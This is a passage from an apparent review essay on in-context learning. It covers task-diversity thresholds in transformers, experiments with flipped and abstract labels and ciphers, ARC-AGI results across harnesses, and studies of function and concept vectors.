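The first threshold is at about 94 chains. With fewer chains, networks went straight from the simplest general strategy to memorising, while with more they developed an induction head. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer as chains are added. The circuit that predicts better early on also gains an advantage in training. If the output is a weighted sum of two circuits, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the training signal to each is scaled by its weight, so the circuit with the larger weight keeps improving while the other hardly changes.

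They tested this explanation by changing how quickly the network formed an induction head and how quickly it memorised. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorising, by giving part of the network the identity of the chain it was reading, raised the threshold about tenfold. At 94 chains, among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, some formed an induction head early and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Chance can therefore determine whether a network generalises when the number of chains is near the threshold.

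The second threshold is at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, networks learned the general strategy and later replaced it with memorising. The general strategy lasted longer as the number of chains approached 7,000, and Gibson and colleagues think that above this number it lasts indefinitely. They extrapolated to get the 7,000 figure. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that networks memorised, gave about 5,000.

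They attribute this upper limit to capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that converts task vectors into probabilities cut the number of chains the circuit could usefully memorise by a factor of ten. Most of the difficulty was in retrieving the right table rather than identifying the chain. This may be why the number of weights is such a poor guide to when Raventós's networks would stop memorising.

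The task-vector circuit could also generalise. When the vector was large enough to hold a whole table of probabilities, and training included enough chains, the stripped-down circuit could predict new chains without an induction head. A task vector in a language model may therefore identify a stored rule or carry a rule worked out from the examples, so its presence does not show that the model memorised the task.

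### A model that can be solved exactly

Most of these findings come from running networks and measuring what they do. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, studied a network simple enough to analyse with equations. It has one layer and one attention head, and it leaves out the step that normally turns attention scores into shares. Its prediction is then a linear function of its trainable weights, v, and training follows the equation

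dv/dt = b − Av

where A and b depend only on the training data and the penalty on large weights. The equation has an exact solution, so the researchers could calculate the error on training prompts and on new ones at any moment.

One experiment compared training on 10 prompts with training on 100, using ten inputs and 100 examples in each prompt. Training error fell in both cases, but error on new tasks rose during training with 10 prompts and fell steadily with 100. In a further simplified version, the network has 100 relevant weights, and each training prompt fixes one combination of them. Ten prompts leave 90 combinations undetermined, so many settings of the weights fit the training data, and most of them fail on new tasks.

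This gives an exact mechanism for the idea that more tasks leave fewer solutions, which Huh and colleagues proposed for much larger models. It is weaker evidence about task diversity, because every training prompt in the model has its own task. Adding tasks therefore also adds data, and the calculation cannot separate the two effects, whereas Raventós and colleagues varied them independently. The network also cannot compute the memorising estimator's exponential weights. It memorises particular prompts instead, which is ordinary overfitting. Bai and Huang note that the change from memorising to generalising is not strictly a phase transition, since they studied networks and data sets of finite size.

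### From synthetic tasks to language

The synthetic experiments refute one strong version of the ensemble account, in which transformers can only average or select among tasks from their training. Ordinary training can lead them to a general method even when memorising would give a lower loss. But this doesn't establish that a particular language model has learned a general method for a particular task. The thresholds also don't transfer between settings, since they range from 94 to more than 16,000 tasks and change with the problem, the network and the training method.

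For language, it is hard even to count the tasks. Translating menus and translating contracts could count as one task or two, and Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to divide a body of text into tasks. Language tasks also overlap. French and Spanish translation share much of their vocabulary and grammar, whereas in the regression experiments the coefficients of one task give no information about those of another. A thousand overlapping tasks may therefore provide less variety than a thousand independent ones. But a component that many tasks share is useful more often, which should make a general version of it more worth learning.

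Another difference is that ridge regression solves every task in its family, whereas no known formula covers translation, arithmetic and rhyming. A language model might learn a general method for each of these and still be unable to combine them, like the network that learned lines and waves. It would then be general on tests that vary the words to be translated but narrow on tests that combine translation with another task. Yadlowsky and colleagues caution that task families and their combinations are much harder to define in natural language. They also tried to train a version of their network on tokens instead of continuous numbers, but its loss hardly fell, so they could not check whether their results held in a setting even slightly closer to language.

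How often each task is repeated also matters. At 32,768 tasks, Raventós's main network was trained on each task about 3,900 times. A language model is trained on some tasks far more often than that and on others only once or twice. If the trade-off between loss and complexity applies to language, common tasks are the most worth memorising.

These experiments don't support the idea that size alone makes a network more abstract. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more when the number of tasks stayed the same, and complexity had less weight in the equation they fitted for those networks. Developers usually train larger language models on more text, which may add new tasks or only more examples of old ones. In Raventós's experiments, more examples of old tasks worsened performance on new ones whenever the number of tasks was below the threshold.

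## Can models learn rules from examples that they cannot have memorised?

Nobody can list every task in a language model's training text, so researchers studying what a model learns from a prompt usually alter a familiar task. If the change makes memory of the original task useless or misleading, a correct answer must depend at least partly on the examples.

### Changing the labels

The simplest alteration leaves the inputs alone and changes their labels. In this table, each column is a separate prompt, with four labelled film reviews followed by a new one:

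| Review | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| Dull and far too long | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| Clever and moving | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| I wanted my money back | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| I laughed all evening | ? | ? | ? | ? |

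A narrow specialist that stores the link between cheerful reviews and the word "positive" should answer "positive" to the first three prompts and have no answer to the fourth. A model with a general variable for sentiment and a way to attach any label to it should answer "negative" to the flipped prompt and "foo" to the unrelated one. Random labels don't distinguish between the two accounts because they contain no rule to learn, so either kind of model can fall back on what the words usually mean.

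*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on prompts whose examples had random labels. The tests covered 26 data sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, but only six for GPT-3, and usually gave the models 16 examples. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, and the models still did better than with no examples.

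Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their set-ups. When they replaced the labels with random English words, scores fell by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label directly. They concluded that examples mainly show a model the kind of input text, the possible answers and the format. Brown and colleagues had suspected something similar about some of GPT-3's gains.

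The result is a little weaker than it sounds. Some of the models were hardly better than chance on many classification tasks even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much.

Xie and colleagues' account of Bayesian task selection explains why random labels might do so little harm. Suppose a model gives reversed sentiment a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and each label is nine times more likely under the task it fits. With eight right labels and eight wrong ones, the evidence cancels out and the odds stay at 999 to 1 in favour of the usual task. But when 16 labels are chosen at random, ten or more are wrong about 23% of the time, and the same calculation then favours the reversed task. A model that followed this calculation would have lost more accuracy than Min and colleagues measured. The models they tested evidently gave the labels less weight, or allowed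 for some of them being mistakes.

Flipped labels give much stronger evidence against the prior. By the same arithmetic, four flipped examples are enough to raise the probability of reversed sentiment from 0.1% to 87%. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 flipped examples of each class and scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, compared with 9.7% for a perfect reversal, and Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%.

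Wei and colleagues describe this as an ability that emerges with size. Their claim is partly circular, because they class GPT-3 as a "small" model, despite its 175 billion parameters, on the grounds that it never fell clearly below chance. The PaLM models are better evidence because they differ only in size.

When the labels were unrelated to the task, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion. Additional examples also helped large models more than small ones. The largest models could classify lists of numbers by a linear rule, a task where word meanings don't help.

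*Instruction tuning*, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, had opposite effects on the two tests. It improved the 8-billion-parameter PaLM by 9.6 points on unrelated labels, but no instruction-tuned PaLM fell below chance when all the labels were flipped. A model can therefore be good at inferring a rule from examples and still fail to follow one that contradicts the ordinary meaning of "positive", so failure on flipped labels is poor evidence that a model can't learn from its prompt. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models also usually did significantly worse with flipped labels, even with as many examples as the experiment allowed.

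### Measuring recognition and learning separately

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used these alterations to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They measured recognition by accuracy with random labels, because the pairings contained no information. To measure learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed all other wording that might reveal the task. They reassigned these new labels for each prompt after finding that models already associated "0" with negative reviews.

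They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, the smallest with 350 million parameters, on 16 classification data sets. The two measures behaved very differently:

| | Random labels (recognition) | Abstract labels (learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | Above chance, even with 8 examples | Mostly worse than with random labels |
| Larger models | About the same | Much better |
| More examples | Little change | Little change in small models, clear gains in large ones |

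With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with real ones. As models grew, correct labels became more useful, but random labels didn't. This effect of scale explains most of the apparent conflict with Min and colleagues, whose experiments mainly used models of up to 13 billion parameters.

These models are all several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the results do rule out the view that examples only ever help a model recognise a task, because a model could not use a fixed link between reviews and the word "positive" to work out whether to answer 0 or 1.

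The models had very little to learn from the examples, though. Once a model has inferred that the labels stand for sentiment, 0 and 1 can be assigned in only two ways, so the examples supply one bit of information. Even a task with six classes has only 720 possible assignments, or about 9.5 bits. The difficult part, telling a good review from a bad one, still comes from training. An attention head like the one Olsson and colleagues found, which attended to earlier lines of the same category, could supply the new label by copying it from those lines.

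That mechanism would still need a representation of sentiment that works apart from the usual labels, so the results count against specialists tied to their output words, but not against separate specialists for sentiment, topic and toxicity that share a general way of naming their outputs. Pan and colleagues similarly concede that models may be mapping patterns in the prompt to concepts from training, which would be an advanced form of task recognition. They also found that abstract labels worked less well for the harder task of judging whether one sentence implies another, where the models seemed to rely more on prior knowledge.

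### Consistent and inconsistent ciphers

Labels can change while the inputs still reveal the task. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, therefore altered the inputs by swapping some of the words for others. In this invented example, "today" always replaces "love":

    I today this phone → positive
    My kids today it → positive
    You will today the colour →

Such a cipher is reversible, since each replacement stands for exactly one original. The comparison prompt replaces the same word with a different random word each time:

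    I today this phone → positive
    My kids engine it → positive
    You will river the colour →

Both prompts replace the same words and leave the same words readable. With either one, a model can recognise a product review from words like "phone" or "colour" and use whatever it learned about the labels. Only the first prompt, which uses the reversible cipher, replaces words in a consistent pattern. If a model does better on that prompt, the extra accuracy must come from the pattern. The model can't have memorised it, because Fang and colleagues generated it at random.

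They swapped only words of similar frequency, so that rare words wouldn't make one version harder, and chose examples that contained the disguised words in the test case where possible. (The cipher works on tokens, so it can also replace parts of words.) With 20 examples, these were the gains from the reversible cipher, in percentage points:

| Data set | Share of vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
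|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50% | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 60% | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 30% | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 10% | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The gain averaged about 3.3 points and was positive in 13 of the 16 cases, but not every case is informative. For instance, OLMo scored about 26% on HellaSwag with either cipher, while guessing among the four choices would give 25%.

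More examples helped on the review tasks. Llama's gain on Amazon reviews rose from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 10.1 with 50. On HellaSwag, the gain fell from 2.5 points to 0.8. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was more accurate than the 8-billion one on both ciphers, but its gap in accuracy between the two ciphers was no larger. This differs from the abstract-label results, where learning grew with model size, although only two sizes were compared here.

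Fang and colleagues point out that the gap doesn't measure the total amount of learning. Anything a model learns equally well under both ciphers cancels out, and disguising half the vocabulary makes the task so hard that large gains are unlikely.

The gap also doesn't show that the models deciphered anything. In the example, a model could use "today" as a clue because it appears in positive reviews, without working out that it means "love". The model would still be learning from the prompt, but only a link between a word and a label. This shortcut would help most with sentiment, where single words are good clues, and least with pronouns. The gains follow that order for most of the models, though Qwen's 9.5 points on HellaSwag are an exception.

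Fang and colleagues looked for signs of deciphering inside Llama with the logit lens, a technique that reads a model's intermediate layers as if they were its final one. They checked which word the model predicted just before each disguised word. As the number of replacements grew, the deeper layers began to rank the substitute above the original under the reversible cipher but not under the random one. They take this as weak evidence that the model began to understand the cipher. But the reversible prompt repeats each substitute many times and the random prompt doesn't, so the model could produce the same result just by predicting that recent words will recur.

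### Rules for strings of symbols

Tasks built from formal rules, such as saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, leave even less for a model to recognise. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, Adrian de Wynter (2025) tried to account for memorisation, prompt wording and differences between the examples and the test cases. According to DAIR.AI's summary, the study covered four language models and nine families of formal tasks, with 0 to 100 examples and 1.89 million predictions per model.

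De Wynter argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning. The study uses the framework known as PAC, for "probably approximately correct", in which a learner succeeds if, given enough examples,

P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

In the standard version of this definition, a model has learned a task if its error is probably small on new cases from the same distribution as the examples. A model can meet this standard without learning the intended rule. Suppose the task is to say whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, and every string in the prompt contains at most two. The rule "say even unless there is exactly one 1" fits all the examples and will make no mistakes on new strings of that kind, but it fails on a string with three 1s.

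De Wynter found that as the number of examples grew, the choice of model, the prompt style and the distribution of the examples made less difference to accuracy. But the models relied on regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to shifts between the examples and the test cases. This sensitivity was especially strong with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. Accuracy also varied between tasks that were formally similar. De Wynter concluded that this kind of learning is not robust and has limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks.

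A general ability to infer formal rules should give similar results on formally similar tasks, so the variation in results counts against such an ability. But it doesn't show that the models were selecting memorised tasks, because two rules in the same formal class can still differ in how hard they are for a transformer to compute, or in how many misleading regularities a typical prompt contains. The sensitivity to shifts fits a third possibility, which both accounts of few-shot learning allow. A model may work out a rule from the prompt, but one that is too shallow.

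### Familiar rules in altered settings

A *counterfactual task* keeps a familiar rule and changes the setting in which it applies. Take analogies between strings of letters. If "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "i j k" should become "i j l", because the last letter moves forward by one. That puzzle could easily be in the training text. Now suppose the prompt introduces a different alphabet, which runs m, q, a, t, r, f, k, and gives this example:

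    m q a → m q t
    a t r →

The answer is "a t f". A model that has only memorised the usual alphabet will tend to output "a t s". A model can use the list in the prompt if it has learned a concept of "the next one" that applies to any ordered list.

The type of mistake matters more here than the accuracy. "A t s" would mean that the model fell back on the familiar alphabet, while "a t k" looks more like the model understood the analogy but miscounted along the list. The altered version also adds a step, because the model has to find "r" in an unfamiliar list before it can move forward. That step could lower accuracy, so a fair test would also ask the model which letter follows "r" in that list. If it can't answer, we can't infer anything about analogies from its failure on this one. The narrow explanation becomes much more likely if it answers correctly but still gives "a t s" for the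 analogy.

Success is ambiguous in the same way as with random ciphers, since a freshly shuffled alphabet may still be a familiar kind of puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-2 and extended reasoning

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which grew out of work by François Chollet, are the best-known attempt to test models on new rules. Each task in the first two versions is a few-shot prompt with its own rule. It shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden transformation, then asks for the result on another grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, states that at least two members of the public solved each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, without training.

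Current models do very well on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's July 2026 article *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also passed 90%, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary published the same month. A model that could only retrieve complete, memorised transformations would score far lower on tasks it had never seen.

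But these systems can reason at length before they answer, which makes it hard to tell how much they infer directly from the examples. Suppose a model finds the right rule in a single step only 2% of the time, but can write down a guess, check it against the examples and try again. After 200 independent guesses, it has a 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%, chance of having found the rule. Its final score would be excellent even though it had not become any better at finding the rule in a single step. The model might check its guesses with a general procedure but generate them with many narrow ones.

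ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes these reasoning systems from base language models, which answer tasks from the first two versions in a single shot. Single-shot scores would more closely reflect the few-shot learning that the two accounts are meant to explain.

The other difficulty is that models may have been trained on similar puzzles. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the ARC Prize competition, so developers have had plenty of opportunity to learn what the puzzles are like. A model could have been trained on many similar grids without seeing any of the test tasks. It would then have learned the usual elements, such as symmetry, counting and objects that move until they hit something, and a new task would often rearrange them. This resembles the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, which used new coefficients in a familiar type of problem. If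 the model combines the elements freely, the result supports the abstraction account, but only within the range of rules that ARC puzzles use.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In the paper introducing it, Chollet (2026) reported that humans could solve every environment while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The benchmark still tests in-context learning, because the model has to improve from information it receives during the game, but it isn't few-shot prompting, because the model gets no worked examples.

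The score measures efficiency as well as success. As The Decoder explained at the launch, each level earns

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A system that completed every level, but needed about 3.6 times as many actions as the human baseline, would score only 7.8%. Low scores therefore don't reveal how many levels a model failed to finish.

Results also depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them.

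| System | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% in one harness and 62.7% in another, each the best score any system had achieved in that harness. Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI had separately reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with its own settings, which retained reasoning and condensed old context.

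Both of Astra's results come from the same model, so the gap between them reflects how much of its earlier work it could use, not what it had learned in training. The missing 37 points on the Standard harness therefore do not show that Astra was unable to infer the rules.

The amount of reasoning had a large effect in one harness and almost none in the other:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
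|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extended reasoning before each move can't fully explain Astra's success, since the model scored 96.7% with that setting at "none". But the test still doesn't measure one-step learning, because Astra could see the result of each move and build on it, which gave it many chances to correct a bad first guess.

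Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize uses the number of actions to measure how much experience a player needs, and by that standard Astra learned the games faster than people did. But an experienced player of puzzle games also needs few actions, because most of the rules are already familiar, so we can't tell from action counts alone whether Astra learned the rules quickly or recognised them.

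### Familiar mechanics and new combinations

Results from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games that Guanghan Ning maintains, illustrate this concern. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On one puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, when it had no results from play to learn from. This was an unusually clear case of task recognition. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8.

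Ning says the pattern fits training on data from that genre of game, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and hasn't explained the gain. The failure on an unfamiliar combination resembles that of Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformers, which could predict lines and waves but not their sum. The result comes from only one game, and no equivalent result is available for Astra, the newer model, which may not have the same weakness.

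### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct answer can also rest on a rule that the task's designer never intended. Suppose the intended rule in a grid puzzle is to remove the smallest object, and in all three examples the smallest object happens to be blue. "Remove the blue object" fits just as well. If a puzzle has ten irrelevant features, each with an even chance of matching the intended one in any example, the probability that at least one matches in all three is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74%. Careful designers try to remove such coincidences, but a model that uses features people ignore may find some that the designers missed. Scoring only the final grid won't show which rule the model used unless the two rules give different answers on the test case.

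Such luck is less likely to last in ARC-AGI-3, because a player has to keep using the rules it has inferred over many moves and in later levels. ARC-AGI-3 also provides some evidence about which rules a model is using. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes tracked objects, coordinates and unfinished plans in a compact notation it had invented. One entry reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and others record the order in which to extend and retract parts of a mechanism.

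These notes deserve more weight than an explanation that a model gives after answering. In the Standard harness, the model uses them to carry its conclusions to later moves, so a badly mistaken rule should soon hurt its play. The notes suggest that Astra represents at least some games in terms of objects and general rules, instead of matching each screen to a remembered response. But a note about a player's position could come from one component that tracks objects in any game or from many that each cover a familiar type of game.

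## Does a model represent a task once, whatever the form of the prompt?

A user can ask for the opposite of "wet" by giving worked examples, by writing "Give the opposite of this word", or by asking a multiple-choice question. If the model has an abstraction for opposites, it should use the same internal signal in all three cases. To test this, researchers have tried to extract the signal for a task from one prompt and use it in another.

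### Extracting a task from a prompt

Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in 2023. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, set out the procedure. For antonyms it goes like this:

1. Give the model many prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, wet →" and keep the ones it answers correctly.
2. Record what each attention head adds to the residual stream at the last arrow, and average this over the prompts. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to "wet" or "hot" and keeps what the antonym prompts have in common.
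3. Shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "hot → small, big → cold, wet →", so that they no longer point to a rule.
4. Run the shuffled prompts with one head's output replaced by its average from step 2. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

   score = P("dry" | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P("dry" | shuffled prompt)

If the replacement raises the probability of "dry" from 5% to 12%, the head scores 0.07. The antonym function vector is the sum of the antonym averages for the heads that score highest across many tasks (Davidson and colleagues used 20). This vector is then added to the residual stream at the last arrow of a prompt with no examples, such as "salty →", about a third of the way through the layers.

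If the method works, the model answers "sweet", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites.

Hendel and colleagues published a similar method for producing "task vectors" in the same year. Instead of selecting heads, the method takes the entire residual stream at the last position, from one middle layer, as Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. The few-shot prompt ends in a dummy word, so the vector doesn't contain the answer to the real question. The researcher then overwrites the residual stream with this vector at the same point in a prompt without examples.

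If either method succeeds, a single vector can replace the examples, and later layers can apply it to new words. But the vector contains no antonyms and may only activate a specialized sub-network that stores them, which would be consistent with the ensemble account. All the prompts in step 1 also have the same format, so the average could include "put one English word after the arrow" as well as "give the opposite".

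### Changing the format

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether function vectors carry over from one prompt format to another. They used Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). The tasks covered seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, translation, and cause and effect. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in all.

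Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation were nearly at right angles. In the larger Llama model, vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90. The vectors therefore grouped by format. Vectors for antonyms and synonyms in one format were more alike than vectors for antonyms in two formats.

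Such vectors could still share a task signal. Suppose each one is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a task part of length 1, and that different parts are at right angles to each other. Two tasks in the same format then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while the same task in two formats has a similarity of 0.1. Later layers might still use the small shared part and ignore the rest. Testing this requires inserting the vectors into the model and observing what it does.

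Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent the relation in any format. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts, and gave the head a high score if the outputs were similar for prompts that shared a relation and different for prompts that didn't. A *concept vector* is the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs. Concept vectors grouped by relation across formats, partly because the researchers chose the heads for this property.

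These heads were mostly not the ones that make up function vectors. Depending on the model, the two lists of top 20 heads shared between zero and four heads. In the smaller Llama model, though, the lists overlapped more than chance would predict. The two lists of top 100 shared 28 heads, while random lists drawn from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 10.

Seeing whether the concept vectors can change an answer is a better test of them. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with examples of one relation followed by examples of English–French translation. When the first relation was antonyms, the larger Llama model completed "salty →" with the beginning of a French translation 49% of the time and with "sweet" 2%. They then added antonym vectors from each format. The table gives the largest changes in probability, in percentage points.

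| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (beginnings of French words) | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model start a multiple-choice answer, and the one from French prompts made it produce French antonyms. In the larger models, vectors from Spanish prompts pushed answers towards French almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did, so even the format part of these vectors seems to be somewhat general, something like "answer in a foreign language".

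Concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but their effects were usually smaller. They could strengthen a relation that the examples had already suggested, but they couldn't introduce one, and they did almost nothing in prompts without examples. Activation patching also did not identify their heads as causes of the answer. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that language models do contain abstract representations of relations, but that these don't mainly drive few-shot performance. They suggest, without testing either idea, that the concept heads might detect the task while other heads carry it out, or that they might belong to a backup circuit.

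This is a problem for the abstraction account, but it doesn't mean that each format has its own sub-network. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activity from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, the same function-vector heads again had the largest effects. The models seem to use one set of heads for both formats but send a different signal through them in each.

### Examples and instructions

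Instructions are a harder test because they contain no examples. Davidson and colleagues adapted the function-vector method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They had a large Llama model write instructions for 50 data sets and used the five that worked best for each data set. Where the original method used shuffled examples, they used irrelevant text and instructions for other tasks. Most of their experiments were on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, in versions with and without instruction tuning.

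In the best models, adding an instruction vector to a prompt with neither examples nor instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the models used mostly different heads for instructions and examples. The top 20 heads for each had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Even four is more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 from 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

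A model has to process a written instruction differently from a set of examples, so one would expect it to use different heads for them at first. It could still arrive at a common representation later. The shared heads did tend to be in later layers, where their activity was more similar for examples and instructions. But Davidson and colleagues found no single vector that worked for both.

Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, possibly because the two contain different information. However, adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so at least part of the benefit came from a stronger signal.

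Another of their results suggests that models share some of the mechanisms that act on these vectors. Instruction vectors from the instruction-tuned models worked almost as well in several of the base models, which lack that tuning, and much better than the base models' own instruction vectors. Those base models could evidently act on a signal that they were poor at producing. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, though, the transferred vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

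Davidson and colleagues point out that their method can't rule out a common representation. It identifies only the few heads with the largest effects, and they found that the effects of instructions were spread more thinly across heads than those of examples.

### Representing the task only when it is needed

A model may even represent the task in more than one way within a single prompt. Li and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on 14 simple tasks, and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 models. Their prompts marked each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". They extracted a vector at each of these formatting tokens and inserted it at the matching place in a prompt without examples.

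Only the colon just before an answer reliably gave a vector that restored the task. Vectors from the other formatting tokens mostly gave near-zero accuracy. Yet once the model had read one complete example, a simple classifier could identify the task from almost any of those tokens, even among tasks with a shared vocabulary, so it wasn't just recognising typical words. The model had information about the task throughout the prompt, but put it into a usable form only when it was about to answer.

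This is compatible with an abstraction, since a program can also call the same procedure repeatedly. How much of a task one vector covers is more informative. One vector sometimes covered the whole answer when a prompt asked for the same operation on several words, but it covered only the first operation when the prompt asked for different ones, such as an antonym for the first word and something else for the second. Signals for the later operations formed at the commas between answers, but inserting those signals alone didn't fully restore the operations.

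The antonym vector also depended on the surrounding task. In the largest Gemma model, prompts that asked for one antonym, three antonyms, or an antonym followed by something else produced similar but distinguishable vectors. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the difference may come from the vocabulary of the later tasks.

The method worked poorly on two of the 14 tasks, which involved counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The models became more accurate at both as prompts included more examples, but vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. The representation may have been spread over several tokens or layers, which a method that copies one token at one layer would miss.

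### A stable arrangement of concepts

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a common representation in the whole residual stream rather than in individual heads. They studied models as they matched descriptions to words, as in "Earth's natural satellite ⇒ moon". The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 correctly identified 75% of 1,854 objects after one example and 88% after 24.

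They looked for a *subspace*, a limited set of directions in the residual stream, in which the objects kept the same arrangement from layer to layer. For instance, "moon" might always be close to "star" and far from "spoon". They found one that began around the middle of the model's 80 layers and persisted to the late ones. The subspaces found with different sets of examples also became more similar as the sets grew.

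To test whether the model used this subspace, Xu and colleagues corrupted part of a prompt and then restored only the activity in the subspace, at a single layer. The corruption lowered the log-probability of the right answer, and the table shows how much of that loss the restoration recovered at the best layer, with 24 examples.

| Corrupted part | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Descriptions in the examples | 91% |
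| Words in the examples | 88% |
| Description to be identified | 98% |

Keeping only the subspace at a given layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance, except in the final layers. Removing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by more than 1 in the most affected layers. If these are natural logarithms, the probability fell to about a third of what it was, so the model still had other ways to reach the answer.

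They also tested whether the arrangement stayed the same when the examples changed. They took the difference in activity between two objects under one set of examples, rotated it to fit a second set, and added it to a prompt from the second set. This shifted the answer from one object towards the other almost as well as a difference taken from the second set.

These results suggest that the model uses a stable arrangement of concepts, but they don't show that it represents the task only once. Xu and colleagues derived the subspace from differences between answers to the same task, and their "contexts" differed in their examples but not in their format. Their comparison with random directions is also a weak test, because they had chosen directions that captured most of the variation between objects, and one would expect those to matter more. They report similar effects on other tasks, including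 antonyms and capital cities, but less distinct effects in smaller models.

### Variables in place of words

A model can also be abstract about the words in a prompt. Consider these lines:

    lamp ^ fork ^ lamp
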